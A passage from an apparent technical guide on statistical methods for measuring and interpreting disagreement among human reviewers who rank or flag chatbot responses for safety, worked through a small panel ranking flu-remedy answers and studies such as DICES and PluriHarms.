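Here p is the share of reviewers who prefer X to Y, s₁ is X's Borda score among them, and s₂ is X's score among the rest. Both scores run from 0 for last place to 1 for first. If everyone agrees about X and Y, that pair adds nothing. Setting α = 0 gives the original measure, in which a lone dissenter counts as much as half the panel. With α = 1, pairs that split the reviewers evenly count most.

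In the split panel, the five reviewers who prefer B to C all put B second, for a score of 2/3, and the other four put it last, for a score of 0. The gap is therefore 2/3, as it is for B against D. Everyone ranks A ahead of B, so that pair adds 0, and the average of the three gaps with α = 0 is 0.44.

| Response | Split, α = 0 | Split, α = 1 | Scattered, α = 0 | Scattered, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
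| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Which response is the most divisive on either panel depends on α. With α = 0 it is C in the blister case, largely because one reviewer put it first, and with α = 1 it is the double dose. For panels this small, α = 1 seems the safer default for finding camps, though it also gives less weight to a lone expert's objection.

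Noise can also produce high scores. If every possible ranking of four responses appears equally often, each response scores 0.56 with either value of α, which is higher than B's 0.44. The developer therefore can't tell from a high score alone whether a panel has camps and still has to read the position counts.

Colley and colleagues prove that a quick search can divide the panel into the two groups that disagree most about a given response. The search orders the reviewers by where they ranked the response, then tries each place to cut that order in two. For B in the split panel, the best cut separates the four pharmacists from the other five reviewers. For C in the scattered panel, it separates one reviewer from the other eight. The division is more useful than the score itself, because the developer can use it to decide whose written reasons to read.

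Divisiveness is harder to estimate than a consensus. In the French data, Navarrete and colleagues needed about 40,000 preferences to come close to the full sample's ordering by win rate, but about 300,000 to come as close to its ordering by divisiveness. Colley and colleagues found that, on lists of more than ten items, deleting 10 to 20% of the comparisons was enough to badly disrupt the ordering by divisiveness. On a list of eight, adding about 35% more rankings, designed to change the result, could turn the least divisive item into the most divisive. So these scores suit full rankings of a few responses much better than scattered comparisons of many models.

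### One centre or two

Another approach asks how much better two consensus rankings would describe the panel than one. Faliszewski and colleagues generalize the Kemeny ranking by choosing k central rankings and counting each reviewer's distance only to the nearest. Their polarization index is the drop in the total distance from one centre to two, scaled so that two equal groups with opposite rankings score 1:

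polarization = 2 × (total with one centre − total with two) / (number of reviewers × largest possible distance)

In the split panel, every reviewer's ranking matches one of the two centres, ABCD or ACDB, so the total distance drops from 8 to 0 and the index is 2 × 8 / 54, or 0.30. In the scattered panel, the best pair of centres is ABCD and BACD, which leaves three reviewers at distance 1 and one at distance 2. The total drops from 8 to 5, so the index is 2 × 3 / 54, or 0.11.

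The index separates the two panels, but on short lists it can be high even when a panel has no camps. Suppose 24 reviewers each give a different one of the 24 possible rankings of four responses. The total distance is 72 with one centre and 44 with two, ABCD and DCBA. The polarization index is therefore at least 0.39, which is higher than the split panel's. The index for equivalent panels falls as lists get longer, and Faliszewski and colleagues report 0.23 with eight candidates and 0.13 with 20.

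The scattered panel differs from the split one in the distance that remains after the second centre. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) therefore looks at the whole series of totals, partly because there is no obvious way to weight them into one index. For one to four centres, the totals are 8, 0, 0, 0 for the split panel and 8, 5, 3, 2 for the scattered one. These totals describe the difference between the panels better than any of the indices. Comparing the split panel's two centres also shows that only B has moved relative to the other responses.

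Reviewers in real groups rarely all give the same ranking. Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting*, treat polarization as the separation between groups relative to the spread inside them, and prove how large that separation must be before the best division into two groups is certain to recover them. Suppose the reviewers in each group lie within one swap of their centre, and the smaller group has four ninths of the panel. The guarantee then requires the centres to be more than 8.5 swaps apart, but two rankings of four responses can't be more than 6 apart. The theorem covers the split panel only because everyone within each group gave the same ranking. On a short list, groups with any internal variety may still be real, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best division will recover them.

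Duchin and Tapp also extend the Kendall distance to rankings with ties, which the other calculations here leave out. If one reviewer ties two responses and another ranks one above the other, that pair counts as half a disagreement. For example, a reviewer who ties B with C but otherwise agrees with the ranking ABCD is at distance ½ from it.

### Which reviewers conflict

In *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts*, Sargsyan (2026) identifies which reviewers disagree with each other, instead of which responses they disagree about. His method draws a graph with a point for each reviewer and a line between any two who ranked some of the same responses. A line counts as a conflict if the two reviewers ranked their shared responses in a different order.

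The total number of conflicts is also misleading. The scattered panel has more conflicts (32 out of 36) than the split panel (20 out of 36) because a single swap counts as much as a complete reversal. The pattern of the lines is more informative. In the split panel, the conflicts are exactly the lines between a pharmacist and a non-pharmacist.

A table of margins doesn't record who cast which vote. In the scattered panel, three reviewers prefer B to A and two prefer D to C, but the table doesn't show that one reviewer (BADC) did both. In the split panel, the margins happen to show that the same four reviewers are the minority in both narrow votes. All nine put C ahead of D, so anyone who puts D ahead of B must also put C ahead of B. In most panels, the margins don't show whether the same people are in both minorities. The graph doesn't show which response is disputed, though, so it can only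 supplement the margins.

When nine people have all ranked the same four responses, grouping identical rankings gives the same information faster. The method is more useful when reviewers see different responses. Suppose one reviewer compares only A and B and prefers A, a second compares only B and C and prefers B, and a third compares only C and A and prefers C. No two of them share more than one response, so the graph contains no conflict, but no single ordering satisfies all three. Sargsyan detects such cases by combining the reviewers' preferences. A program draws an arrow for each preference and looks for a loop, which takes about a millisecond for five reviewers and twelve alternatives.

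He contrasts this with HodgeRank, an older method that scores each response so that the gaps between scores match the margins as closely as possible, and then examines the remaining differences. The scores leave 13% of the squared margins unexplained on the split panel, against 2% on the scattered panel, so HodgeRank does detect a problem. However, the largest remaining difference is on C against D, the one pair without A that nobody disputes. It shows where the scores fit worst, which isn't necessarily where the reviewers disagree.

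### Resampling the reviewers

The measures so far describe only the nine people who took part. A developer also needs to know whether nine similar people would have produced the same consensus, and the bootstrap gives a rough answer. A program draws nine reviewers at random from the panel, allowing repeats, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It finds the Kemeny ranking of this new panel, repeats the process at least a thousand times, and tallies the resulting rankings.

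In the split panel, the Kemeny ranking is the one that most of the drawn reviewers submitted. Each draw has a 4/9 chance of picking a pharmacist. Pharmacists form a majority in about 37% of resamples, and B then falls from second place to last. In the scattered panel, B never comes last, because no reviewer ranked D above it. The ranking is again ABCD in about 80% of that panel's resamples, and in most of the others A and B swap places.

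An even quicker check is to remove one reviewer and see whether the result changes. Removing one of the five non-pharmacists makes ABCD, ACBD and ACDB tie with a total distance of 8. Removing any one person from the scattered panel doesn't change the result.

Contucci and colleagues make the same point about electorates divided almost equally between opposite rankings. Small changes in who votes decide the result, so choosing the ranking with the smallest total distance is effectively random. They prefer rankings that suit everyone about equally. In the split panel, that would be ACBD, which is one swap away from every reviewer's ranking. Squared Kemeny and Borda also return ACBD. Borda is also more stable under resampling, with B last in only 5% of resamples and tied with D for last in another 11%. Because bootstrap results depend on the rule, a report should always state which rule produced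 them.

As with the Bayesian fit, adding reviewers makes the result more stable but doesn't make the reviewers agree. If 90 reviewers split 50 to 40 in the same way, the pharmacists' ranking would win only about 12% of resamples. The bootstrap also can't add anyone who wasn't on the panel. If the nine had included no pharmacists, every resample would have put B second.

For results that cover many prompts, the program should draw whole reviewers, each with all of their judgements. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this on the DICES safety ratings. They simulated two models' ratings, made one set worse by altering 30% of it at random, and checked how clearly a test could tell the two apart. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when each reviewer drawn kept their ratings across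 all the conversations, and 0.019 when the program drew reviewers afresh for each conversation. The lower p-value looks more convincing only because drawing reviewers afresh doesn't account for a strict reviewer being strict every time. Drawing whole reviewers requires a dataset that gives each reviewer the same identifier throughout.

### Counting flags

Flags need their own count. Suppose all nine reviewers of the flu answers flag D, the whisky, and the four pharmacists also flag B.

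*Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) studies measures for yes-or-no votes like these. One obvious index averages the gap between the yes share and the no share across all items. They found that it scores 0.10 when voters say yes to half the items at random, but 0.49 when they say yes to a quarter at random. Safety flags are usually rarer still, so the index would make almost any panel look united.

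Another of their indices adjusts for the number of yes votes. On the flu answers, 4 of the 13 flags go against the majority, so the score is 1 − 4/13, or 0.69. Without D on the list, only the four flags on B would remain, all of them against the majority, and the score would be 0. The score depends heavily on whether the list includes a response that everyone condemns. With four responses, it is better to print the number of flags on each.

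### A report for one prompt

Indices are useful for sorting thousands of prompts, and the divisiveness score with α = 1 is a reasonable first choice. For a prompt that someone will look at, the report can show the counts themselves, which fit on half a page. For the flu question, the report could read as follows.

Nine reviewers, four of them pharmacists, ranked four responses to a prompt asking what to take for flu in order to sleep. They ranked the responses from safest to riskiest without seeing each other's rankings. No reviewer tied or skipped any responses.

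Consensus: ABCD (Kemeny). Borda gives ACBD.

| Response | Times placed 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th | Flags | Place in resampled Kemeny rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 9 | 1st in all |
| B | 0, 5, 0, 4 | 4 of 9 | 2nd in 63%, last in 37% |
| C | 0, 4, 5, 0 | 0 of 9 | 3rd in 63%, 2nd in 37% |
| D | 0, 0, 4, 5 | 9 of 9 | last in 63%, 3rd in 37% |

In pairwise votes, A beats B, C and D by 9–0 each, and C beats D by 9–0. B beats C and D by 5–4 each.

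The four dissenting reviewers both ranked response B last and flagged it. All four are pharmacists, and they explained in writing that the sachet already contains paracetamol.

A program can fill in everything except the reasons, which somebody has to read.

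## Telling reviewer error from a real division of opinion

The half-page report on the flu question shows that four reviewers put response B last, but four people could have made the same mistake independently. A probability calculation can show how likely that is. One ranking per person is not enough evidence to tell whether the reviewers would stand by their rankings or why they gave them.

### Could four people have made the same mistake?

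Under the Mallows model fitted to the split panel (centre ABCD, φ = 0.275), a reviewer has a 3.2% chance of submitting ACDB. The expected number of ACDB rankings from nine reviewers is 0.29, but four reviewers submitted it. The chance of four or more is about 1 in 8,500.

That figure overstates the evidence because nobody named ACDB in advance, and any of the 23 rankings other than ABCD could have attracted attention by turning up too often. The standard Bonferroni correction multiplies the chance by 23, which gives about 1 in 370.

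The value of φ also came from these nine rankings, but with ABCD as the centre, no value of φ raises the chance above 1 in 1,250, or about 1 in 55 after the correction. Moving the centre to the compromise ACBD doesn't help either. Under the model, three or four reviewers would then submit ACBD itself on average, and the chance that none would is 1.4%.

The scattered panel passes the same test. Its most common dissenting ranking, BACD, appears twice, while the model predicts about one appearance. Under the model, a count that high would occur more than a quarter of the time.

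So the four matching rankings probably have a common cause, though the test can't show whether it is shared knowledge or a shared misreading.

### Fitting more than one centre

A mixture model treats the panel as several groups. As Sørensen and colleagues set it out for the Mallows model, each group has its own centre and spread. If group g makes up a share w(g) of the population, has the centre c(g) and the dispersion φ(g), then:

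P(ranking r) = Σ over groups g of w(g) × φ(g)^d(r, c(g)) / Z(φ(g))

A mixture of Plackett–Luce models has the same form, except that each group has its own set of strengths instead of a centre and a spread:

P(ranking r) = Σ over groups g of w(g) × P(r under Plackett–Luce with group g's strengths)

Each reviewer's group is unknown and is usually inferred by expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating each reviewer's membership and refitting the groups. For the split panel, suppose EM starts with two groups of equal size, centred on ABCD and ACDB, both with φ = 0.3.

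In the expectation step, a reviewer who wrote ABCD is at distance 0 from the first centre and distance 2 from the second. The odds are 1 to 0.3², so this reviewer has a 92% probability of belonging to the first group. By the same reasoning, each pharmacist has a 92% probability of belonging to the second group.

The maximisation step then refits each group, weighting each reviewer by these probabilities. The shares become 55% and 45%, the centres do not change, and the two values of φ fall to about 0.04 and 0.07. In the next round, every reviewer belongs to one of the groups with a probability above 99%. The method soon converges to shares of five ninths and four ninths, with no spread inside either group.

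EM improves the fit at every round, but it can stop at a solution that is only better than nearby ones. If both groups had started with the same centre and spread, they would have stayed identical. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022) therefore runs EM from 20 random starting points and keeps the best result.

The developer also has to choose the number of groups. Adding groups never makes the best fit worse, and six groups would reproduce the scattered panel's six different rankings perfectly. A common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

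BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of reviewers) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. Each group's centre, spread and share count as one parameter each, but the shares must sum to 1, so a one-group model has two free parameters and a two-group model has five. The split panel's BIC is 40.5 with one group and 23.4 with two. The scattered panel's BIC is also 40.5 with one group, but with two it would be at least 41.2, even if the two groups fitted the rankings as well as any model could.

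This result is encouraging but fragile, because BIC is an approximation for large samples and there are only nine reviewers. *MSmix* (2024), a software package for Mallows mixtures, illustrates the usual routine by fitting one to six groups to a real dataset and choosing three. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022), which tests the approach on simulated sets of 2,000 rankings, describes BIC as a guide to weigh alongside the groups' size and separation and any prior knowledge. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) tests a Bayesian alternative on 200 or 1,000 simulated people. For the flu question, the fact that all four dissenters are pharmacists is better evidence for two groups than the BIC is.

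### When no amount of data reveals the groups

Some kinds of data can't reveal the groups even with unlimited reviewers, because two different sets of groups would produce exactly the same answers. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose half of one population ranks four responses ABCD and the other half ranks them BADC. A second population is split evenly between ABDC and BACD. If each reviewer ranks only three of the four, the two populations look identical. On A, C and D, for instance, half the reviewers in each population answer ACD and half answer ADC. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B are the same ones who prefer C to D.

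Zhao, Piech and Xia prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce groups is unidentifiable when the list has 2k − 1 items or fewer, and that two groups are identifiable from four items or more. The four flu answers are therefore enough for two groups but not for three. Zhao and colleagues apply this result to an earlier analysis that divided Irish voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. Four groups would need at least eight candidates, so quite different blocs might explain the same votes equally well.

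The limit is less severe on longer lists. Zhao and colleagues show that with ten items, up to 24 groups are "generically" identifiable, meaning that ambiguous cases exist but have probability zero if the strengths and shares are drawn at random.

Paired choices contain less information than choices among three responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) describes a population in which half the people want exactly the opposite of what the other half want. If each person makes one paired choice, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Asking each person for their favourite of three responses distinguishes the two cases, provided that the responses vary enough and the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

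Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a more optimistic result in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*. They show that anonymous paired choices among five or more items generically identify two Bradley–Terry groups, meaning that they do so outside a set of exceptional cases. The two findings are compatible because equal-sized groups with opposite preferences are one of those exceptions. But finding the groups in populations close to that exception may take an enormous number of votes, and developers most want to find them when a panel is evenly divided.

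Li and colleagues' method, also named MoPLEx, lengthens short rankings by having a language model write extra responses and placing them all below the ones already ranked. It then uses EM to fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models. They tested it on two datasets where they knew the true groups.

| Measure | Dataset | Best earlier method | MoPLEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings assigned to the right group | UltraFeedback, 4 groups | 27.2% | 70.9% |
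| Rankings assigned to the right group | Persona, 12 groups | 19.6% | 57.1% |
| Pairs of responses ordered correctly | UltraFeedback | 63.3% | 75.0% |
| Pairs of responses ordered correctly | Persona | 57.7% | 76.4% |

These gains are large, but none of the groups consists of human reviewers who disagreed. UltraFeedback's four groups are scoring criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and Li and colleagues kept only cases where the criteria gave different rankings. Persona's groups are synthetic user profiles. A single ranking model also beat MoPLEx on the truthfulness criterion, by 74.5% to 70.5%.

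Placing the extra responses last would cause problems in safety work. Li and colleagues report that over 81% of them scored below the existing responses, so placing them last is a reasonable shortcut for general quality. In the flu case, though, it would mean treating every new answer as riskier than the one suggesting a large whisky. A developer who needs longer rankings should ask the reviewers to rank more responses.

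### What one prompt leaves open

Even with four responses and two clear groups, nine reviewers give only a rough idea of how many other people would rank B last, and a smaller group can go undetected. If only two of the nine had been pharmacists and the other seven had all written ABCD, the test of fit, repeated with a new φ, would have given a chance of about 13% after the correction, which few people would call evidence of a division.

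We also can't tell from one ranking per person whether anyone holds a settled view. Suppose all nine reviewers are undecided between two ways of judging the flu answers, and on any day each has a five-ninths chance of writing ABCD and a four-ninths chance of writing ACDB. The observed rankings are then just as probable as under the mixture with two permanent groups.

Following the same reviewers across several prompts can separate these explanations. If a second prompt also divided the panel 5–4 and dissent had nothing to do with the person, the chance that the same four reviewers would be in the minority again would be 1 in 126. The chance that they would be in the minority on both that prompt and a third 5–4 prompt would be about 1 in 16,000.

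Mixture models can use the same information. EM-DPO, a method from Chidambaram and colleagues, multiplies the probabilities of all a reviewer's choices before estimating which group the reviewer belongs to. Several choices can therefore give strong evidence of the group even when each gives only weak evidence. If each choice favours one group by odds of 3 to 1, five choices together favour it by 243 to 1.

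However, this calculation assumes that each reviewer belongs to the same group on every prompt. Pharmacists may agree about cold remedies but disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be. It seems safer to pool prompts on one subject first, and to combine subjects only if the same reviewers agree with each other in each subject.

### Asking the same people again

Having reviewers judge the same responses on two occasions gives separate evidence about whether their views are stable. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that this retesting is necessary when reviewers choose between paired responses. An even vote could come from reviewers who all waver, from two equal groups with firm opposing views, or from reviewers with no preference who had to pick one. No analysis of single anonymous votes can distinguish these cases, however many votes there are.

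With repeated votes, the calculation is simple. Count a choice of the first response as +1 and the second as −1, and let τ be the variance between reviewers' average choices. Then:

chance that two reviewers disagree − chance that one reviewer disagrees with themselves = τ / 2

If a population divides over B and C in the same proportions as the split panel, two people chosen at random disagree 49% of the time. If everybody has a firm view, nobody reverses their own choice, and the gap between the disagreement and reversal rates is 49 percentage points. If everybody wavers as described above, each person reverses their choice 49% of the time, and the gap is zero. Real reviewers would probably fall in between. In the three-day retest described earlier, people changed sides in 24 of 75 cases, or 32%. At that rate the gap would be 17 points, so about a third of the disagreement would be persistent.

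Nine reviewers can be enough to rule out the extreme case, in which all of them waver. The chance that nine wavering reviewers would all repeat their rankings of the flu answers is about 1 in 460. If two of the nine switched, the result would be inconclusive, because at least seven of nine wavering reviewers would repeat their rankings about 10% of the time.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person's two answers are related only through that person's stable tendencies. A reviewer who remembers the first answer breaks this assumption and looks more settled than they are. Leaving several weeks between the sessions, shuffling the responses and mixing the repeated prompts with new ones helps prevent this. Reviewers also need a "no preference" option, because repeated votes alone can't distinguish indifference from other kinds of wavering.

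*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the larger retests of safety judgements. A group of 96 raters judged 990 conversations with a chatbot, answering 24 safety questions and one about whether the conversation made sense. Each conversation received 40 sets of ratings. Four months later, Aroyo and colleagues repeated the whole exercise with 96 raters, only 19 of whom had taken part the first time.

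Of those 19, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Aroyo and colleagues call this consistency inadequate. A count of 3,199 is certainly bad. Nobody could have re-answered more than 24,750 questions (25 for each of 990 conversations), so that rater reversed at least 13% of their repeated answers. Ten contradictions are much harder to interpret without knowing how many answers each person repeated, because ten would be very few for someone who repeated several thousand.

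In the same study, the raters were close to evenly divided on about a quarter of the conversations, with between 15 and 25 of the 40 votes on each side. The published figures don't show how much of this division would remain if each rater always gave the same answer to the same conversation. Aroyo and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups, which suggests that some of the division would remain.

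### Answers made up on the spot

The strongest objection to treating disagreement as information is that some reviewers may have had no opinion until they filled in the form. Ghafouri and colleagues base this argument on sixty years of survey research. When the same people answered the same political questions months apart, many gave what looked like random answers, and survey results can change sharply when "I don't know" becomes an option. Other people form a judgement from whatever the wording brings to mind. A mixture model fitted to such answers might find groups that exist only because of how the prompts were phrased.

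Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people rated consistently in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each person's ratings within three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a similar request in more technical language at 0.

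Three pairs are limited evidence for a general claim, and whether the two versions in a pair are equivalent is a matter of judgement. For example, someone might read the technical version of the reactor request as an engineering question about power output. Ratings also differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases, so most changed little with the wording.

They also examined 44 cases in another dataset, PRISM, where a person had scored the same exchange twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no real opinion, 14 to judgements made on the spot, four to faults such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the counts give some evidence about its causes but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

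Removing inconsistent reviewers could substantially change safety labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent reviewers from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing unstable answers doesn't explain all of this change, since some close majorities would also change if the same number of people left at random. A filter for consistency may also favour people who call everything harmful, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

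Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four checks: repeating an item, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and asking about other items that involve the same value. For the flu question, these checks and an option to abstain would work as follows:

| Check | If the rankings were made up on the spot | If the panel has a stable division |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question after several weeks | Different reviewers put B last | The pharmacists put B last again |
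| Reword B without changing its advice | B moves up or down with the wording | B keeps its place |
| Show the responses in another order | Rankings follow the order on the screen | Rankings stay the same |
| Ask about other hidden double doses | The objectors change from one question to the next | The same four object |
| Offer "I can't judge this" | Many reviewers choose it | Few reviewers choose it |

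Passing all these checks would show that the four pharmacists mean what they say, but they could still be wrong or understand "safe" differently from everyone else. To find that out, someone has to interview the reviewers or read their written reasons.

### Scoring each reviewer's reliability

Many developers would prefer to decide automatically which reviewers to trust. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining clinicians' judgements when nobody knows the correct answers. Applied to safety flags, the method estimates how often each reviewer flags dangerous responses and how often they flag safe ones. It uses the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating which responses are dangerous and re-estimating each reviewer's rates.

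This works well when people make separate mistakes. A reviewer who flags at random soon loses influence, while one who is too strict still contributes because the model corrects for the strictness. But the method assumes that, given the true answer, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption fails when five reviewers all overlook the paracetamol in a sachet.

Suppose the split panel's nine reviewers check 100 responses about medicines. All nine flag 10 of them, nobody flags 70, and only the four pharmacists flag the remaining 20, which contain hidden double doses. Either the 20 are safe and the pharmacists wrongly flagged 22% of the safe responses (20 of 90), or the 20 are dangerous and the other five reviewers missed two thirds of the dangerous ones (20 of 30).

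Dawid–Skene usually starts from the majority vote, which labels the 20 responses safe. Measured against these labels, the other five reviewers have never missed a dangerous response, so the model treats the absence of a flag from them as proof of safety. The 20 responses therefore stay labeled safe in every later round, and the model counts the pharmacists' flags as false alarms. EM never reaches the second explanation, which fits the data far better (a log-likelihood of −157 against −223, where higher is better).

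Starting EM from several points would find the better solution here, but it wouldn't always work. If all nine reviewers had flagged 30 responses and none had flagged 50, with the same 20 in dispute, treating the pharmacists' flags as false alarms would fit better than treating the others' lack of flags as misses, by −229 to −238. This would happen even though the pharmacists know just as much in both cases and only the number of easy responses has changed.

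Later models apply the same idea to preferences. Liu and colleagues describe a version of Bradley–Terry with a reliability number β for each reviewer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

A reviewer with β = 0 chooses at random, and a reviewer with a high β follows the shared scores closely. Liu and colleagues point out that a single β per reviewer is too crude, because a reviewer can be reliable on one kind of prompt and unreliable on another. Newer versions let β vary with the kind of prompt or the reviewer's background.

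Such a model could learn that pharmacists behave differently on questions about medicines, but β still measures how well a person's choices match scores estimated from everyone's choices. If most of the panel prefers the double dose, it can score higher, and the pharmacists' β on medicines will then fall. Other models fit separate scores for each person or group, but they don't determine whose scores are correct.

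To measure reliability without relying on the majority, a developer needs some answers from outside the panel. For medicines, the developer could add 20 responses whose ingredients someone has checked against the packets, half of them with a hidden double dose, and record which ones each reviewer flags. These results should be used to judge reliability only on similar questions. Questions of values can't be checked this way, so a low reliability score on them may mean only that the reviewer disagrees with most of the panel.

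## What disagreement among safety reviewers reveals

Even if a retest showed that the same four reviewers always put B last, the cause could be the response, the reviewers or the instructions. Large studies of safety judgements offer some evidence for each.

Most of these studies collected ratings or labels instead of rankings, so their results apply only partly to rankings. A label depends on how strict a reviewer is as well as on how the reviewer compares the responses. If one reviewer calls three of the four flu answers unsafe and another calls only one unsafe, their labels conflict on two answers, yet both may rank the answers ABCD. A group that objects slightly more to every response will therefore produce many conflicting labels but no conflicting rankings, while a group that objects to one particular response will differ from other reviewers in both. Results about labels apply more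 directly to flags, which are also yes-or-no judgements.

### Who disagrees in DICES

DICES, the founding dataset in this area, was built to record how views of safety vary between groups. When Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) described it in *DICES Dataset*, most projects collected three to five ratings per conversation. In the DICES conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer, and raters judged its last reply. The paper concentrates on the 123 US-based raters who all judged the same 350 conversations. The recruiters aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They later dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers, which left 104. The rest of the dataset is the 990 conversations from the four-month retest, rated by people in India and the United States.

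Each of the 104 raters answered 16 questions per conversation, on harmful content, bias, misinformation, political views and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's verdict was "unsafe". Just over 60% of the 36,400 verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Because a single "yes" is enough, a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions, independently each time, would call 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. Two raters can also give the same "unsafe" verdict for different reasons, such as hate speech and a plug for a brand.

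Which group of raters agrees most depends on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with each other more than other groups did on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, but White raters had the highest agreement when it was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

It is more useful to ask whether members of a group agree with each other more than with everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this into an index:

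group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means that the grouping makes no difference. For the split panel, agreement between two reviewers can be measured as the share of the six pairs of responses that they put in the same order. The pharmacists agree with each other on all six pairs and with the other reviewers on four, so their index is 1.5. If someone instead grouped four reviewers by a trait unrelated to medicines, and two of them happened to be pharmacists, the index would be 0.93. A value below 1 suggests that reviewers are divided by something other than the trait used to group them.

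To check whether a result could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the raters' personal details many times while leaving their judgements in place. Like a bootstrap that draws whole reviewers, the shuffle keeps each person's judgements together. Four of nine reviewers can be labelled pharmacists in 126 ways, and only the true labelling gives the split panel an index as high as 1.5, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.8%. Prabhakaran and colleagues also report results corrected for testing many groups. They found groups with significantly different perspectives in DICES and in a set of social media comments that more than 4,000 people had rated for offensiveness.

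### Combinations of groups

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 verdicts. They used a multilevel model, which in simplified form looks like this:

tendency to answer "unsafe" = this rater's strictness + this conversation's riskiness + effects of the rater's groups

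The model estimates how strict each rater is and how risky each conversation is. Without these estimates, a few strict raters could make their whole group look strict.

Neither ethnicity nor gender alone had a clear effect, except in a mixed "other" category of seven people, but some combinations of the two did. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either gender. Averaging over all women, or over all Asian raters, would have hidden both results.

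These effects are small compared with the differences between individuals and conversations. The identity of the rater and the conversation accounted for 59% of the variation in verdicts. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%, and adding combinations of groups did not raise it further. Some estimates also depend on very few people. Only ten raters were Indigenous, and the estimate that less education made them about three times as likely as White raters to object has a 95% interval from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes the possibility of no effect. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but they report its direction inconsistently, so the finding is hard to use.

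Their screening may have removed some real dissent, because one of the warning signs they looked for was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. They inspected the suspicious raters by hand and excluded 31 of them. A careful rater with an unpopular view might have been kept after that inspection, but the data probably still understate disagreement a little.

The same analysis gives the clearest evidence that raters' objections reflect risk. Experts had graded 656 of the conversations from benign to extreme, and raters were more likely to object to conversations with higher grades. For Indigenous women of average age and education, the model's estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, an increase of 33 percentage points. For comparable White women, the increase was 11 points. Both groups would still rank an extreme conversation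 as riskier than a benign one, so this difference would appear in their verdicts but not in their rankings.

A disagreement about one particular conversation would appear in both. In an example from Homan and colleagues, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% objected, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence in the United States explains the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 2% of the time, or in about seven of 350 conversations, and they chose the example to illustrate their point. But the content of this conversation gives a reason to expect a gap in this direction, which most chance differences would lack.

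### The same order with different scores

Scales with more than two points add another difficulty, because people use them differently. Suppose two pharmacists score the flu answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (completely harmful). The first gives A 0, C 1, D 3 and B 4. The second gives A 0, C 1, D 2 and B 3. Both rank the answers ACDB, but a developer who treats a score of 3 or more as unsafe would record a disagreement about D, the whisky answer.

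In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) measure how well a rater's scores track severity. Nobody can observe true severity, so they compare the scores with a yes-or-no safety judgement from either an expert or the other raters. One of their two measures is the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen unsafe item strictly higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

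The other measure tests whether each step up the scale means more risk. For each score s, let p(s) be the share of items with that score that the reference calls unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 4, if these shares never fall as the score rises, then:

monotonic precision area = (sum of p(s) − p(i) over every pair of scores with s above i) / 6

Dividing by 6, the largest possible sum, makes the maximum 1. If the share does fall somewhere, the calculation compares later scores with the highest share reached so far, which lowers the result. Two invented reviewers illustrate the measure:

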